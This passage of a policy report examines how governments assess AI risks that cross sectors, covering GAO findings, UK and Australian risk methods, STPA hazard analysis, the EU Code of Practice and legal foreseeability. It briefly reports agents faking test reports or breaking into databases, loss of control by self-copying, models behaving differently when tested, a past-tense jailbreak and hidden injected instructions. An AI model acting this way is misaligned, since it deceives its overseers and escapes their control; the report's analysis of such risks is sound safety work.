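The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short, that uses of AI were changing quickly, and that they had little data. GAO added that the original template, which most of the agencies had followed, left out the likelihood of each risk, the level of risk, and links between risks and precautions.

The template probably caused more of the gaps than the deadline did. The three things it lacked were also missing from nearly all the assessments. It did have sections for methods, uses and precautions, and almost every agency covered these fully within the same 90 days. This isn't proof, because likelihoods are also harder to produce than lists and every agency faced the same deadline. But a template is easy to correct, so it makes sense to try that first.

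Assessments also need common units before they can be combined. According to the Congressional Research Service, a national database of critical infrastructure that DHS compiled from lists submitted by the states grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and came to include petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear power plants. San Francisco listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York listed its subway stations individually. Agencies that count uses of AI could easily make the same mistake if one counts "customer service" as a single use and another counts every chatbot.

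The agencies could fix all of these faults with more time, a better template and more data. To find other faults, the person checking the set can imagine that each agency has unlimited time, a perfect template and complete knowledge of its own sector, and then ask which questions the agencies still couldn't answer. One is whether the failures would happen together, a question that also arose with the outages in the invented country. GAO's auditors couldn't find this gap with their criteria because they applied them to one assessment at a time.

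### A gap that would remain

Suppose that ten sectors each have a 1% chance of serious failure in any given year, and that their agencies have estimated this correctly. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly three sectors fail in the same year is

120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.0112%,

where 120 is the number of ways to choose three sectors out of ten. Adding the much smaller chances of four or more failures brings the total to about 0.0114%. A year with three or more failures would come about once in 8,800 years.

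Now suppose that half of each sector's risk comes from one model that they all use. In 0.5% of years, a fault in the model makes all ten sectors fail. Each sector also has a separate 0.5% chance of failing for reasons of its own. The chance that a particular sector fails is then

1 − 0.995 × 0.995 = 0.9975%,

which any agency would round to 1%. But the chance that three or more fail in the same year is now about 0.50%, or once in 200 years. Nearly all of this comes from the shared fault, because three independent failures are even less likely than before. The figure is some 44 times higher than in the independent case, although each sector's own estimate has barely changed.

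The result doesn't depend on the extreme assumption that the fault brings down all ten sectors. If the fault occurs twice as often, in 1% of years, but each sector has only an even chance of failing when it does, each sector's own risk stays the same and the chance of three or more failures rises to about 0.95%. The share of the risk that comes from the model matters more. If that share is a tenth instead of a half, and the fault again brings down all ten sectors, the chance is about 0.11%, which is still between nine and ten times the independent figure.

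If sectors fail independently, at least one fails in 9.6% of years. If the shared model accounts for half the risk, failures are bunched together, so this happens in only 5.4% of years, and the chance of a decade without any failure rises from 37% to 58%. A government that judged by past failures would therefore probably feel safer with the shared model, even though it would be far more exposed to a disaster in several sectors at once.

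The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows what share of each sector's risk comes from a common model. That share depends partly on how many organisations use the same suppliers. The calculation also treats all failures within a year as simultaneous. Independent failures that last a few days would rarely overlap, whereas a shared fault could affect every sector in the same week, so the comparison probably understates the difference for a hospital that needs electricity and payments to work at the same time.

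Good sector assessments are still necessary. GAO rightly argues that complete assessments would make it easier for DHS to address cross-sector risks, because the 1% figure has to come from those assessments. Each agency can also record the model and suppliers involved in each serious failure it describes, so that someone can compare the lists across agencies.

### How the UK assesses national risks

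Another way to look for gaps is to begin with threats to the whole country and ask which agency, if any, is dealing with each one. This requires a method for comparing very different dangers. The British government uses one for its confidential National Security Risk Assessment. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version.

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that, for the 2023 register, the owner assesses the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario". This is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations, and not a forecast of what will probably happen. A pandemic scenario, for example, would specify a severe outbreak rather than an average one.

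According to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the government could not compare risks if one department described the best case for its risk and another described the worst. Every risk owner must therefore write a challenging but plausible scenario based on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedents.

The assessors then score the scenario for likelihood and impact. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, gives each scenario a score from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to occur within five years and another score for its impact on health, health care, the economy and society. The national register plots the two scores on a grid. According to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, the impact score reflects deaths, casualties and cost, and the five-year period applies only to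 non-malicious risks such as pandemics. The period for malicious risks such as terrorism is still two years.

A minister can use the grid to compare a flood with a terrorist attack, but a single scenario leaves out the other forms the same risk could take. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government rely less on single worst-case scenarios and consider a wider range. The UK government (2025) responded that it had already made extensive reforms and needed to go further.

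General-purpose AI raises two more difficulties for this method. The department that owns a risk is accountable for it, but it is not obvious which department should own a fault that affects banks, hospitals and power companies. It is also unclear whether growing reliance on AI is an acute risk. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* separately covers long-term problems that can make emergencies more likely or more severe, and reliance on a few models may fit better there than in a scenario that specifies a date and a number of deaths.

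### The Australian stress test

Australia has no national risk assessment of this kind. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, called for a pause on new guardrails for high-risk AI until the government had carried out a gap analysis to find out which risks existing regulators could handle. The Commission made this call during the inquiry that led to its report *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). That August the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, promised such an analysis, according to AAP's *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*.

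Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns on long-term risks, produced its own answer in the same month. It called the study a stress test of AI legislation, although the study was a survey of experts and not an exercise in which organisations rehearse a crisis. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the government on cyber security, reports the results. The 64 experts worked in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. They assessed five threats that cross sectors:

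- **Unreliable agent actions:** an AI agent, which is a system that carries out tasks by itself, pursues the right goal incompetently. For example, it might report security tests that it never ran.
- **Unauthorised agent actions:** an agent competently does something its user did not want, such as breaking into a database while researching a market.
- **Open-weight misuse:** someone removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download.
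- **Access to dangerous capabilities:** a model helps people to carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or other weapons.
- **Loss of control:** an AI system escapes human control, for instance by copying or improving itself.

The researchers adapted the UK method. They asked how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm could be, and whether current government measures were adequate. Moderate harm started at about nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in losses. Significant harm started at 41 deaths or A$200 million, severe harm at 201 deaths or A$2 billion, and catastrophic harm at more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. A threat could therefore count as moderate because of financial losses alone.

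The table gives the percentage of experts who chose each answer. "Likely" means a chance of at least 55%.

| Threat | Moderate or greater harm is likely within five years | Harm would be significant or worse | Current measures are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
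| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The experts mostly thought that the likelier threats would do less damage. They rated loss of control the least likely threat, but 54% of them expected it to be catastrophic if it happened. Their top priority was access to dangerous capabilities. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article by the researchers in The Strategist, puts the chance of that threat at 40–50% and rates its likely harm as severe. It puts the chance of loss of control at 10–20%.

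### How much weight the survey can bear

If the 64 experts were a random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A sample this small makes some of the differences between threats unreliable, such as the one between 47% and 52% in the table, but it has little effect on the finding that most of the experts consider current measures inadequate.

Selection is a bigger problem, because a margin of error doesn't account for it. Good Ancestors helps organise Australians for AI Safety, which publicised the survey and used it to argue for an Australian AI Act. The group's press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), quotes contributors in support, including the head of AI safety at another organisation and an AI governance researcher at MIT. People who work on these threats know more about them than most,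 but they may also have chosen this work because they were already worried. A government would want to see whether a panel chosen by someone else agreed, though the sponsor's interest doesn't make the answers wrong.

A larger survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found comparable concern. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continued. The two surveys asked different questions and their research communities overlap, so this is weaker support than a fully independent study would provide.

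Comparisons with other national risks need even more caution. In The Strategist, the researchers use the British register as a benchmark and argue that all five AI threats exceed risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport. But the British figure for terrorism covers two years, and the Australian figures cover five. If the yearly risk is constant, a 45% chance over five years equals about 21% over two. The British assessors also estimate the likelihood of one specified scenario, while the Australian experts estimated the likelihood of any harm above a fairly low threshold. A single serious cyberattack on a large company could reach that threshold by costing A$20 million. The 10–20% for loss of control is likewise the chance of at least moderate harm, not of a catastrophe that kills more than 1,000 people.

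The published accounts also differ on the period the harm covers. Good Ancestors' key to the severity levels lists deaths and losses without a period, but The Strategist and the press release describe some of them as yearly. Reading a figure as yearly could make the total over five years five times as large.

The answers on adequacy are also limited because an expert who ticks "inadequate" does not have to name the missing law, the regulator that lacks a power or the duty that nobody enforces. The researchers offer better evidence when they point to a particular statute, because a legislator can check the claim and decide whether to change the law. For example, according to The Strategist, Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers AI infrastructure only if it serves the government or other critical infrastructure.

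The list of threats also has gaps. All five threats concern what a model does or how people use it, so the list leaves out an ordinary outage, in which a model that many organisations rely on stops working. If an agent misread the dates in the invented country, the mistake would count as an unreliable action, but the survey would not show that three organisations had made it in the same week. An assessor who starts with threats that cross sectors may therefore still miss common-cause failures.

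### The case for relying on existing law

The Australian government chose to build on existing law. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of its National AI Plan, argues that Australia already has strong laws, most of which apply whatever technology a company uses. A Treasury review found that consumers have the same protections when they buy AI products as when they buy anything else. Regulators keep responsibility for AI in their own fields, where they already have expertise, and the government can add laws when a specific harm requires them, as it did when it made non-consensual deepfake material a crime.

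The researchers behind the stress test accept much of this. They write in The Strategist that existing regulators have most AI risks under control, and that the medicines and aviation regulators are the right bodies to handle AI in medical devices and aircraft. They object that nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI itself. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the government's approach because the uses of AI are so diverse and a gap analysis can deal with them individually.

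Some critics doubt that the approach suits the most advanced models. The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, told the Productivity Commission that conventional regulation can work well for some forms of AI but neglects the uncertain development and general-purpose nature of advanced systems. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* raises concerns about fragmented oversight and warns that flexibility without a clear goal amounts to drift. A new law would also have limits. A duty on foreign developers might be hard to enforce because, as the ADM+S Centre's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* points out, Australia is not a major AI power and has limited influence over the technology.

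Under the plan, regulators are to report gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute, which will monitor AI capabilities and harms and share information across government. This should work when a regulator finds a harm it has no power to stop, but it is less likely to work for a fault that sectors share. In the invented country, each of the three agencies has the legal power to make its own organisation correct the misread dates, so none would report a gap. The institute would learn that the errors came from one model only if it also asked who had supplied the software.

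## Identifying hazards when the uses are not fixed in advance

The experts in the Australian survey rated five threats that researchers had already chosen, and the list left out a simple outage. Safety engineers have methods for making such lists more complete. These methods work well for single-purpose machines, but they start from a description of what the machine is for, and nobody can write a complete description for a general-purpose model.

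### Starting from the intended function

Engineers first write down what a system should do, who will operate it and under what conditions. Then they look for ways it could depart from that description. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that advanced AI is safe, notes that safety assurance always begins with this kind of scoping.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes several ways to organise the search for hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a team combines each quantity in a process with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less", then works out the causes and consequences of each deviation. If a pump should deliver 5 millilitres of a drug per hour, "no flow" might point to an empty bag and "more flow" to a mistyped rate. The structured what-if technique is looser. The team brainstorms about matters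 such as timing and amount, with questions like "What if the dose arrives late?" Both methods depend on knowing what the pump is supposed to do, because the team cannot recognise "more" without knowing the intended amount.

### Two methods on one radiotherapy system

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan a cancer patient during the treatment session and make a new radiation plan from the scan before delivering the dose. Massachusetts General Hospital installed a system for this in 2022, alongside software from other suppliers. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) reports how the hospital looked for hazards and describes two methods.

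Most clinics have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes through the treatment one step at a time:

1. A team from several professions draws a map of every step, from the first scan to the final dose.
2. For each step, the team predicts how it could fail. For example, a planner might import the wrong scan.
3. The team gives each failure three scores, for how likely it is, how hard it is to detect, and how severe it would be if nobody detected it.
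4. The team usually multiplies the scores and deals with the highest results first. On ten-point scales, the wrong scan might score 3 × 5 × 9 = 135, and a late start 8 × 1 × 2 = 16.

Another clinic used FMEA on the same type of system and checked its list of possible failures against the safety events that staff reported in the first year. Some of the listed concerns did not apply, and the list had missed several failures. So FMEA can miss failures even when the machine has one purpose and trained staff operate it.

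FMEA looks for steps or parts that fail. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that many modern accidents instead come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find these. It works from the top down, as the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* puts it, because the team begins with the events it wants to prevent. At Massachusetts General the analysis went as follows:

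1. **Losses and hazards.** The team took five kinds of accident from earlier work, ranging from radiation injury to a damaged reputation, and paired each with a hazard. The hazard for radiation injury was "radiation delivered incorrectly".
2. **Control structure.** The team drew a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back to them. It contained 119 control actions, which are the steps by which staff direct the software, such as entering a prescription.
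3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the team considered what would happen if nobody took it, if someone took it incorrectly, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it lasted too long or stopped too soon. This produced 496 unsafe control actions.
4. **Causes and precautions.** The most frequent causes were distraction or omission (20%), rushing (17%) and poor training (16%). Existing checks would probably catch 257 of the unsafe actions, so the team looked for precautions against the other 239.

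Most of the unsafe actions came from how staff and software interacted, and few from software failures. For instance, a therapist might not know where to enter a patient's position in the new system. About 61% of the hazards that the team linked to these actions were delays or strain on the workflow, so the large total is not a count of serious dangers. The team also changed its procedures during the analysis, so it couldn't measure whether the precautions reduced errors.

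### Where the methods break down

Suppose the developer in the invented country tries FMEA on its model. The process map has only three steps: a request comes in, the model processes it and an answer goes out. The team then has to predict failures, but without a fixed function it can't say which answers are failures or score how severe they would be. A made-up date, for example, is a failure in a discharge letter but not in a short story.

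Inputs cause a similar problem, because their range is hard to describe in advance for a general-purpose model. The radiotherapy team can describe the whole range of its scans, although no two are identical, because every scan shows a patient referred for this treatment. The developer's model receives inputs as different as patient records, lists of payments and repair schedules, and it may also receive web pages in which an attacker has hidden instructions.

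The developer doesn't know the users either. Massachusetts General could list the professions that would operate its system and train them, but the developer knows only its customer, the vendor, and not the nurse who mistakes a draft for a finished letter. STPA is good at finding causes such as a user's mistaken idea of what the software can do, but only if the analyst knows who the users are.

People also disagree about what counts as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives the example of goal misspecification, giving a system an objective that differs from what people really want. Researchers widely accept this as a hazard, but it is unclear whether it is one in any AI system or only in a superintelligent one that deliberately schemes against people.

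Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested how much of STPA still works despite these problems. They applied it to a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature infants, a Canadian system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Unlike the medical systems, the image generators had no fixed purpose, and a boundary such as "use of the demo" was too vague for the analysts to tell whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard. They therefore narrowed the analysis to making and publishing one kind of output, such as a storyboard, and could then identify the controls, which included the artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish.

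The later steps needed fewer changes. The four questions about control actions carried over almost unchanged, but two other parts of the method had to be adapted. First, AI can change places in the control diagram. A doctor who is free to ignore the sepsis warning controls the system, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on every warning, the system in effect controls the doctor. Second, an update or a new use can change what the system does faster than anyone adapts the safeguards. The analysts had to add this cause, which engineers rarely consider for conventional machines. The update that made the model misread dates in the invented country would be an example.

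This is encouraging, although it rests on three cases, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' own values and assumptions affect the result. A bigger limitation is that narrowing the boundary turns a general-purpose model back into a single-purpose system, so someone must repeat the analysis for every important use. At Massachusetts General, seven people met monthly for a year to analyse one system, and each spent several more hours on it between meetings. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which proposes using language models to support this kind of work, calls STPA labour-intensive and says that engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake, as in aviation. Language models could now probably draft much of the list of unsafe actions, but only for uses that someone has already identified.

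The hospital is therefore better able than the developer to identify hazards. It knows that its staff use the assistant for summaries and discharge letters, who those staff are and what a correct letter contains, so it can apply either method to both uses today. This is a strong reason to leave hazard identification to the sectors wherever the uses are known.

### Other places to start

When a model's uses are unknown, an assessor's main options are to start from the model's capabilities, a published catalogue of risks, a system that might be harmed, or records of how people already use the model.

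Developers mostly start from capabilities. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, then work out who might use it that way. This can reveal a danger before the model has any users. But Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers pay less systematic attention to the setting and to "affordances", meaning what a given set-up allows the model to do, such as open patient records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the risks covered by twelve developers' early safety frameworks. All twelve cover weapons, cyberattacks or some other misuse. Only Cohere's explicitly includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, and none lists the failure of a model that many organisations rely on.

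Catalogues cover a wider range of hazards. MIT's AI Risk Repository collects many kinds of risk, and MITRE ATLAS lists the tactics that attackers use against AI systems. A catalogue can remind assessors of risks outside their own field and give different teams a common vocabulary. However, Ziosi and colleagues report a warning that catalogues can seem complete when they are not. Catalogues are also too general to identify all the risks of a particular use. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) points out that current techniques help people think about risks but do not recommend specific ones for a given use. For example, a hospital that finds "false information" in a catalogue still has to work out for itself that a system might leave out a patient's allergy.

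An assessor can also start from the system that might be harmed and work backwards to possible causes. Engineers sometimes do this with a fishbone diagram, which puts the unwanted event at the fish's head and its possible causes on the bones. The health inspectorate might put "patients arrive on the wrong day" at the head and the booking software, the post and the office assistant on the bones. With this approach, the assessor does not need to know everything the model can do. The diagram suits simple causes better than causes that feed back on each other, such as competition between developers, and it misses harms that nobody thought to put at the head.

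Finally, the assessor can look at what users report. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) sorts users' complaints about language models into categories, including misunderstood prompts, lost context and overconfident answers. These are real problems that a designer may not have expected. But users can only report errors they notice, and a wrong date in a well-written letter is easy to miss. Many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so they favour events that attract publicity over those that are most likely or most serious. A newly released model may have no reports at all.

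| Starting point | What it finds | What it misses | Would it find the misread dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | New dangers, especially misuse, before release | Ordinary errors and the effects of the setting | Probably not, because the error is not a dangerous capability |
| Catalogues | Known kinds of risk from other fields | Details of the use, and anything new | Only as a general entry such as "unreliable output" |
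| Affected system | Ways to reach a loss that people already fear | Losses that nobody has imagined, and the same fault elsewhere | Yes, in each organisation separately |
| Observed use | Problems that designers did not expect | Errors that users overlook, and rare or future events | Yes, but only after some letters have gone out |

An assessor mainly concerned with effects across sectors should probably begin with the systems that could be affected, because a country's essential services are limited in number, unlike the uses of a model. Catalogues are most useful afterwards, for checking what the assessor missed. This order would be wrong for biological weapons, where the capability is the best early warning and almost anyone could be affected.

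### How the EU Code of Practice identifies risks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines these starting points in one procedure. Independent experts wrote it, and developers choose whether to sign. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's web page about it, lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the few developers whose models carry "systemic risk" in the Act's narrow legal sense, which is also the sense of the term in the steps below. Measures 2.1 and 2.2 and Appendix 1 contain the procedure:

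1. **Candidate risks.** The developer lists risks that could come from the model, using five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents and "risks to critical sectors or infrastructure". It must also take account of research, incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office.
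2. **Characteristics.** The developer examines the nature of each candidate. Three characteristics are essential and come from the Act's definition: a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and spread along the value chain. Six others merely contribute, such as speed and difficulty of reversal.
3. **Sources.** The developer considers what could give rise to the risk. The Appendix offers 37 possible sources: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies of the model, such as unreliable performance, and 13 affordances and features of the setting.
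4. **Selection.** The developer decides which candidates are systemic risks. It must then add four specified risks whatever it has found.
5. **Scenarios.** For each risk on the final list, the developer writes scenarios of how it might come about. The Code leaves their number and level of detail to the developer, as long as they are appropriate.

The four specified risks are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
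- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The 37 sources extend beyond dangerous capabilities to include the number of business users, interactions with other AI systems, and access to critical infrastructure. A developer that took all of them seriously would consider most of the factors that could contribute to a failure across sectors.

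### Cascading effects and infrastructure in the Code

Appendix 1.2 lists "compounding or cascading" as a characteristic that contributes to a risk being systemic but isn't essential. It describes this as the ability of a risk to "trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions". A risk therefore doesn't need to cascade to count as systemic, and even widespread cascading isn't enough if the risk lacks an essential characteristic.

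The developer might, for example, put the misread dates on its list of candidates as a risk to critical sectors. The errors could spread along the value chain, and in a larger country they might well have a significant effect on the market. But because older models are just as prone to them, the risk would probably fail the test of high-impact capabilities, and the developer could drop it without breaking the Code. If only the newest models were good enough to switch power lines for hours without an engineer, however, a wrong switching decision would be a risk of advanced capabilities, and the resulting blackout would strengthen the case for including it.

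The experts who led the drafting urge the Commission, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, to say clearly that the chapter's duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had expected these duties to fall on only 5 to 15 companies. Under this narrow reading, somebody else has to look for ordinary faults in widely used models.

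The developer must include the four specified risks and also search for others, drawing on examples that include risks to critical infrastructure. But the four risks cover infrastructure only as a target of cyberattacks. A power company that relies on a faulty model isn't under attack, so the final list will include this risk only if the developer adds it.

The developer has little incentive to add risks to the list. It must analyse every risk on it, test the model for that risk, estimate the risk's likelihood and severity, and set criteria for accepting it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must repeat the process until all the identified risks are acceptable, so each addition could delay a release. Measure 4.1 also requires the developer to define measurable capability tiers for each of the four, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.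 For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers don't fit. This flexibility makes sense because no level of capability marks the point at which a country relies too heavily on one model, but it also makes weak criteria harder to spot.

The AI Office has some means to correct this. Measure 7.3 requires each developer to report how it searched the five broad types of risk and what it assumed about the products that would include its model. An official could ask why the developer left infrastructure out. The developer may not know which power companies use its model, and a sector agency could help identify them.

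### Why test results do not predict effects in use

Once developers have a list of risks, they usually test the model for them. They can use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score, or red-teaming, in which people or automated systems try to make the model misbehave. These tests are useful because developers can run them before release and repeat them on new versions. But they only measure how a model behaves under test conditions, and Ziosi and colleagues stress that a capability score alone can't measure risk, which also depends on the setting and the people involved.

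Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital sends 400 letters a day. The old model makes errors in 2% of them, and staff catch 95% of these errors, so 0.4 faulty letters a day reach patients. A new model makes errors in only 1%, but staff come to trust it and catch only 80% of them. Now 0.8 faulty letters a day reach patients, twice as many as before, even though the model makes half as many errors. Testing the model alone could not reveal this increase, because it comes from the change in the staff's checking.

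An average score can also hide a fault that matters a great deal to some users. Suppose a model fails 1% of the questions in a test, and all its errors are on questions about dates, which make up 2% of the test. The model then gets half of the date questions wrong, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses it to write appointment letters.

The product may also differ from the model that the developer tested. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm or empathetic, a change that a vendor could easily make to please customers. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs. The researchers found these errors with a test of their own, but the models' scores on standard benchmarks stayed similar. Someone therefore needs to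 repeat the tests after the vendor's changes.

Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. They don't give an error rate, and even a very reliable model would give some bad answers in a set that large. The study is therefore better evidence that models can do well on benchmarks and still give unsafe answers than of how common those answers are.

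*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance comes more from unstated assumptions than from badly designed tests. A benchmark may assume that a patient asks one clear question, when real patients leave things out, change the subject and come back with more questions. Developers can partly correct this by writing more realistic tests, but some assumptions can't be checked by any benchmark. For example, someone has to follow patients to find out whether a better score on a substitute measure leads to better results for them.

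Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. According to Ziosi and colleagues, evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, and so underestimate what it can do. Small changes in wording can matter too. Bengio and colleagues describe how researchers got around a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on a good result.

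The Code of Practice partly addresses these weaknesses. Developers must show that test results are a good guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere, and must test the model with the tools and software they expect it to have in use. For products built by other companies, they can match those conditions only as far as they know about the products. The hospital can test the finished assistant on its own records, have its own staff check the output, and then compare patients' outcomes before and after introducing it. Such a trial would probably have caught the misread dates in the hospital's letters, if the hospital had repeated it after each update.

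## Judging which effects are foreseeable

People who call an accident foreseeable may mean that somebody predicted it, that a reasonable search would have found it, or that the law should hold someone responsible for it. Even if a repeated trial would have caught the misread dates, it doesn't follow that the developer should have expected them or that the hospital was careless.

Whether anyone predicted an effect, whether an assessor could have foreseen it, and whether a company must pay for it are separate questions. Even if nobody predicted that a new version of the model would misread dates, a clerk could have discovered it in an afternoon by testing the model on fifty old letters. So many people publish warnings about AI that one may closely describe a later accident, but that doesn't show that an assessor could have picked out that warning beforehand. The law sometimes makes a company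 pay for harm it took every care to avoid, and it doesn't always require compensation for harm that everyone expected. Car makers, for example, know that people will die in their cars next year, but they don't pay for every death.

### Foreseeable harm by an unforeseen path

In January 1959 a ship broke loose from its dock on the icy Buffalo River in New York State. It knocked a second ship loose, and both drifted into a lift bridge that the city's staff had failed to raise in time. The bridge collapsed, ice piled up against the wreckage, and the river flooded property upstream. In the *Kinsman* case (1964), a federal appeals court held the ship's operator, the dock's operator and the city liable for the flood damage. Although nobody could have been expected to foresee that exact sequence, a ship drifting in an icy river can obviously damage property, and that danger was the reason for mooring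 ships carefully.

American negligence law generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the path that led to it. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), which concerned a man hit by a car while he stood in a phone booth, California's Supreme Court required only that "the general character of the event or harm" be foreseeable.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how someone describes it. "Something goes wrong with the software" is broad enough to be always foreseeable, while "version 4.2 tells a patient to come in on the wrong Tuesday" is too detailed for anyone to foresee. Lawyers for the two sides will choose different descriptions. "An update introduces errors into appointment letters" seems about right because it is specific enough to suggest a precaution.

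Foreseeability alone doesn't make anyone negligent, since some precautions cost more than they are worth. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss, or B < P × L. Courts use this more as a guide than as a calculation. When organisations share a model, the rule can excuse each of them for skipping a check that would be worthwhile for the group. Suppose that a reliable check for date errors costs €2,000 per update, that one update in 200 introduces such errors, and that they would cost the bank, the hospital and the electricity operator €200,000 each. The expected loss for each is €1,000 per update, so none of them would be careless to skip the check. Their combined expected loss is €3,000, so a single check by the vendor that protected all three would be worth the money.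 Three sector agencies could therefore each correctly conclude that their own organisation had behaved reasonably, even though someone should have run the check.

Courts also award compensation for some cascading effects more readily than others. In a second *Kinsman* decision, in 1968, the same court rejected claims from cargo owners who had paid extra because ships couldn't get past the wreckage, as it considered that loss too remote. If a wrong switching instruction cut power to a district, a patient injured in the blackout would likewise have a better claim than a shop that lost a day's sales. An assessor who counted only losses that might have to be compensated would leave out much of the damage from a failure that spreads across sectors.

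### Purpose and use in European law

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as described in instructions, sales material and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is any other use that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks of both.

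These definitions work well for a radiotherapy machine but are harder to apply to the vendor's office assistant, because "helping with office work" covers almost anything a nurse might type. The vendor could narrow the purpose by writing that the assistant is not for clinical use. But if it sells the assistant to a hospital, it should still expect nurses to summarise patient records with it. The developer has even more difficulty applying the definitions, since its model has no single purpose against which to compare a misuse. For models that carry "systemic risk" in the Act's narrow legal sense, the definition refers instead to reasonably foreseeable negative effects in areas such as public health and safety. This definition does not depend on a purpose, but it sets few limits on what the developer has to consider.

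In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt criticised an earlier draft of the EU AI Act that exempted providers of general-purpose systems if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses. The final Act has no such blanket exemption, but a provider that clearly rules out turning its system into a high-risk one need not give its documentation to a company that turns it into one anyway. That company must then foresee the risks of a system it may know very little about.

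The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software such as AI, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. Such misuse might well also include a tired nurse mistaking a draft for a finished letter.

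Makers have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This standard is much stricter than asking whether the company made a reasonable search, because it depends on what could have been known rather than on what the company knew. The developer could not use this defence for the misread dates, which a simple test would have revealed.

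A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component can also be liable. If a letter is wrong because the vendor's instructions confused an otherwise adequate model, it may be unclear whether the instructions or the model was defective. The patient doesn't necessarily have to settle this, because several companies can be liable for the same damage, and a court may presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. But the directive compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so the bank and the electricity operator would have to rely on their contracts or on other law.

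Another difficulty for American negligence law is that general-purpose models could contribute to almost any type of harm, from a missed appointment to a chemical attack. The harms that a careless shipowner or quarry operator should expect are fairly clear, because ships can drift and explosives can go off. One way to restore a limit on liability is to ask whether the omitted precaution was meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Skipping tests of how the model handles dates would make a developer responsible for missed appointments, but skipping tests for help with weapons would not. If a vendor has retrained the model or changed its instructions, the same test identifies whether the developer or the vendor omitted the relevant precaution.

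### Four sources of surprise

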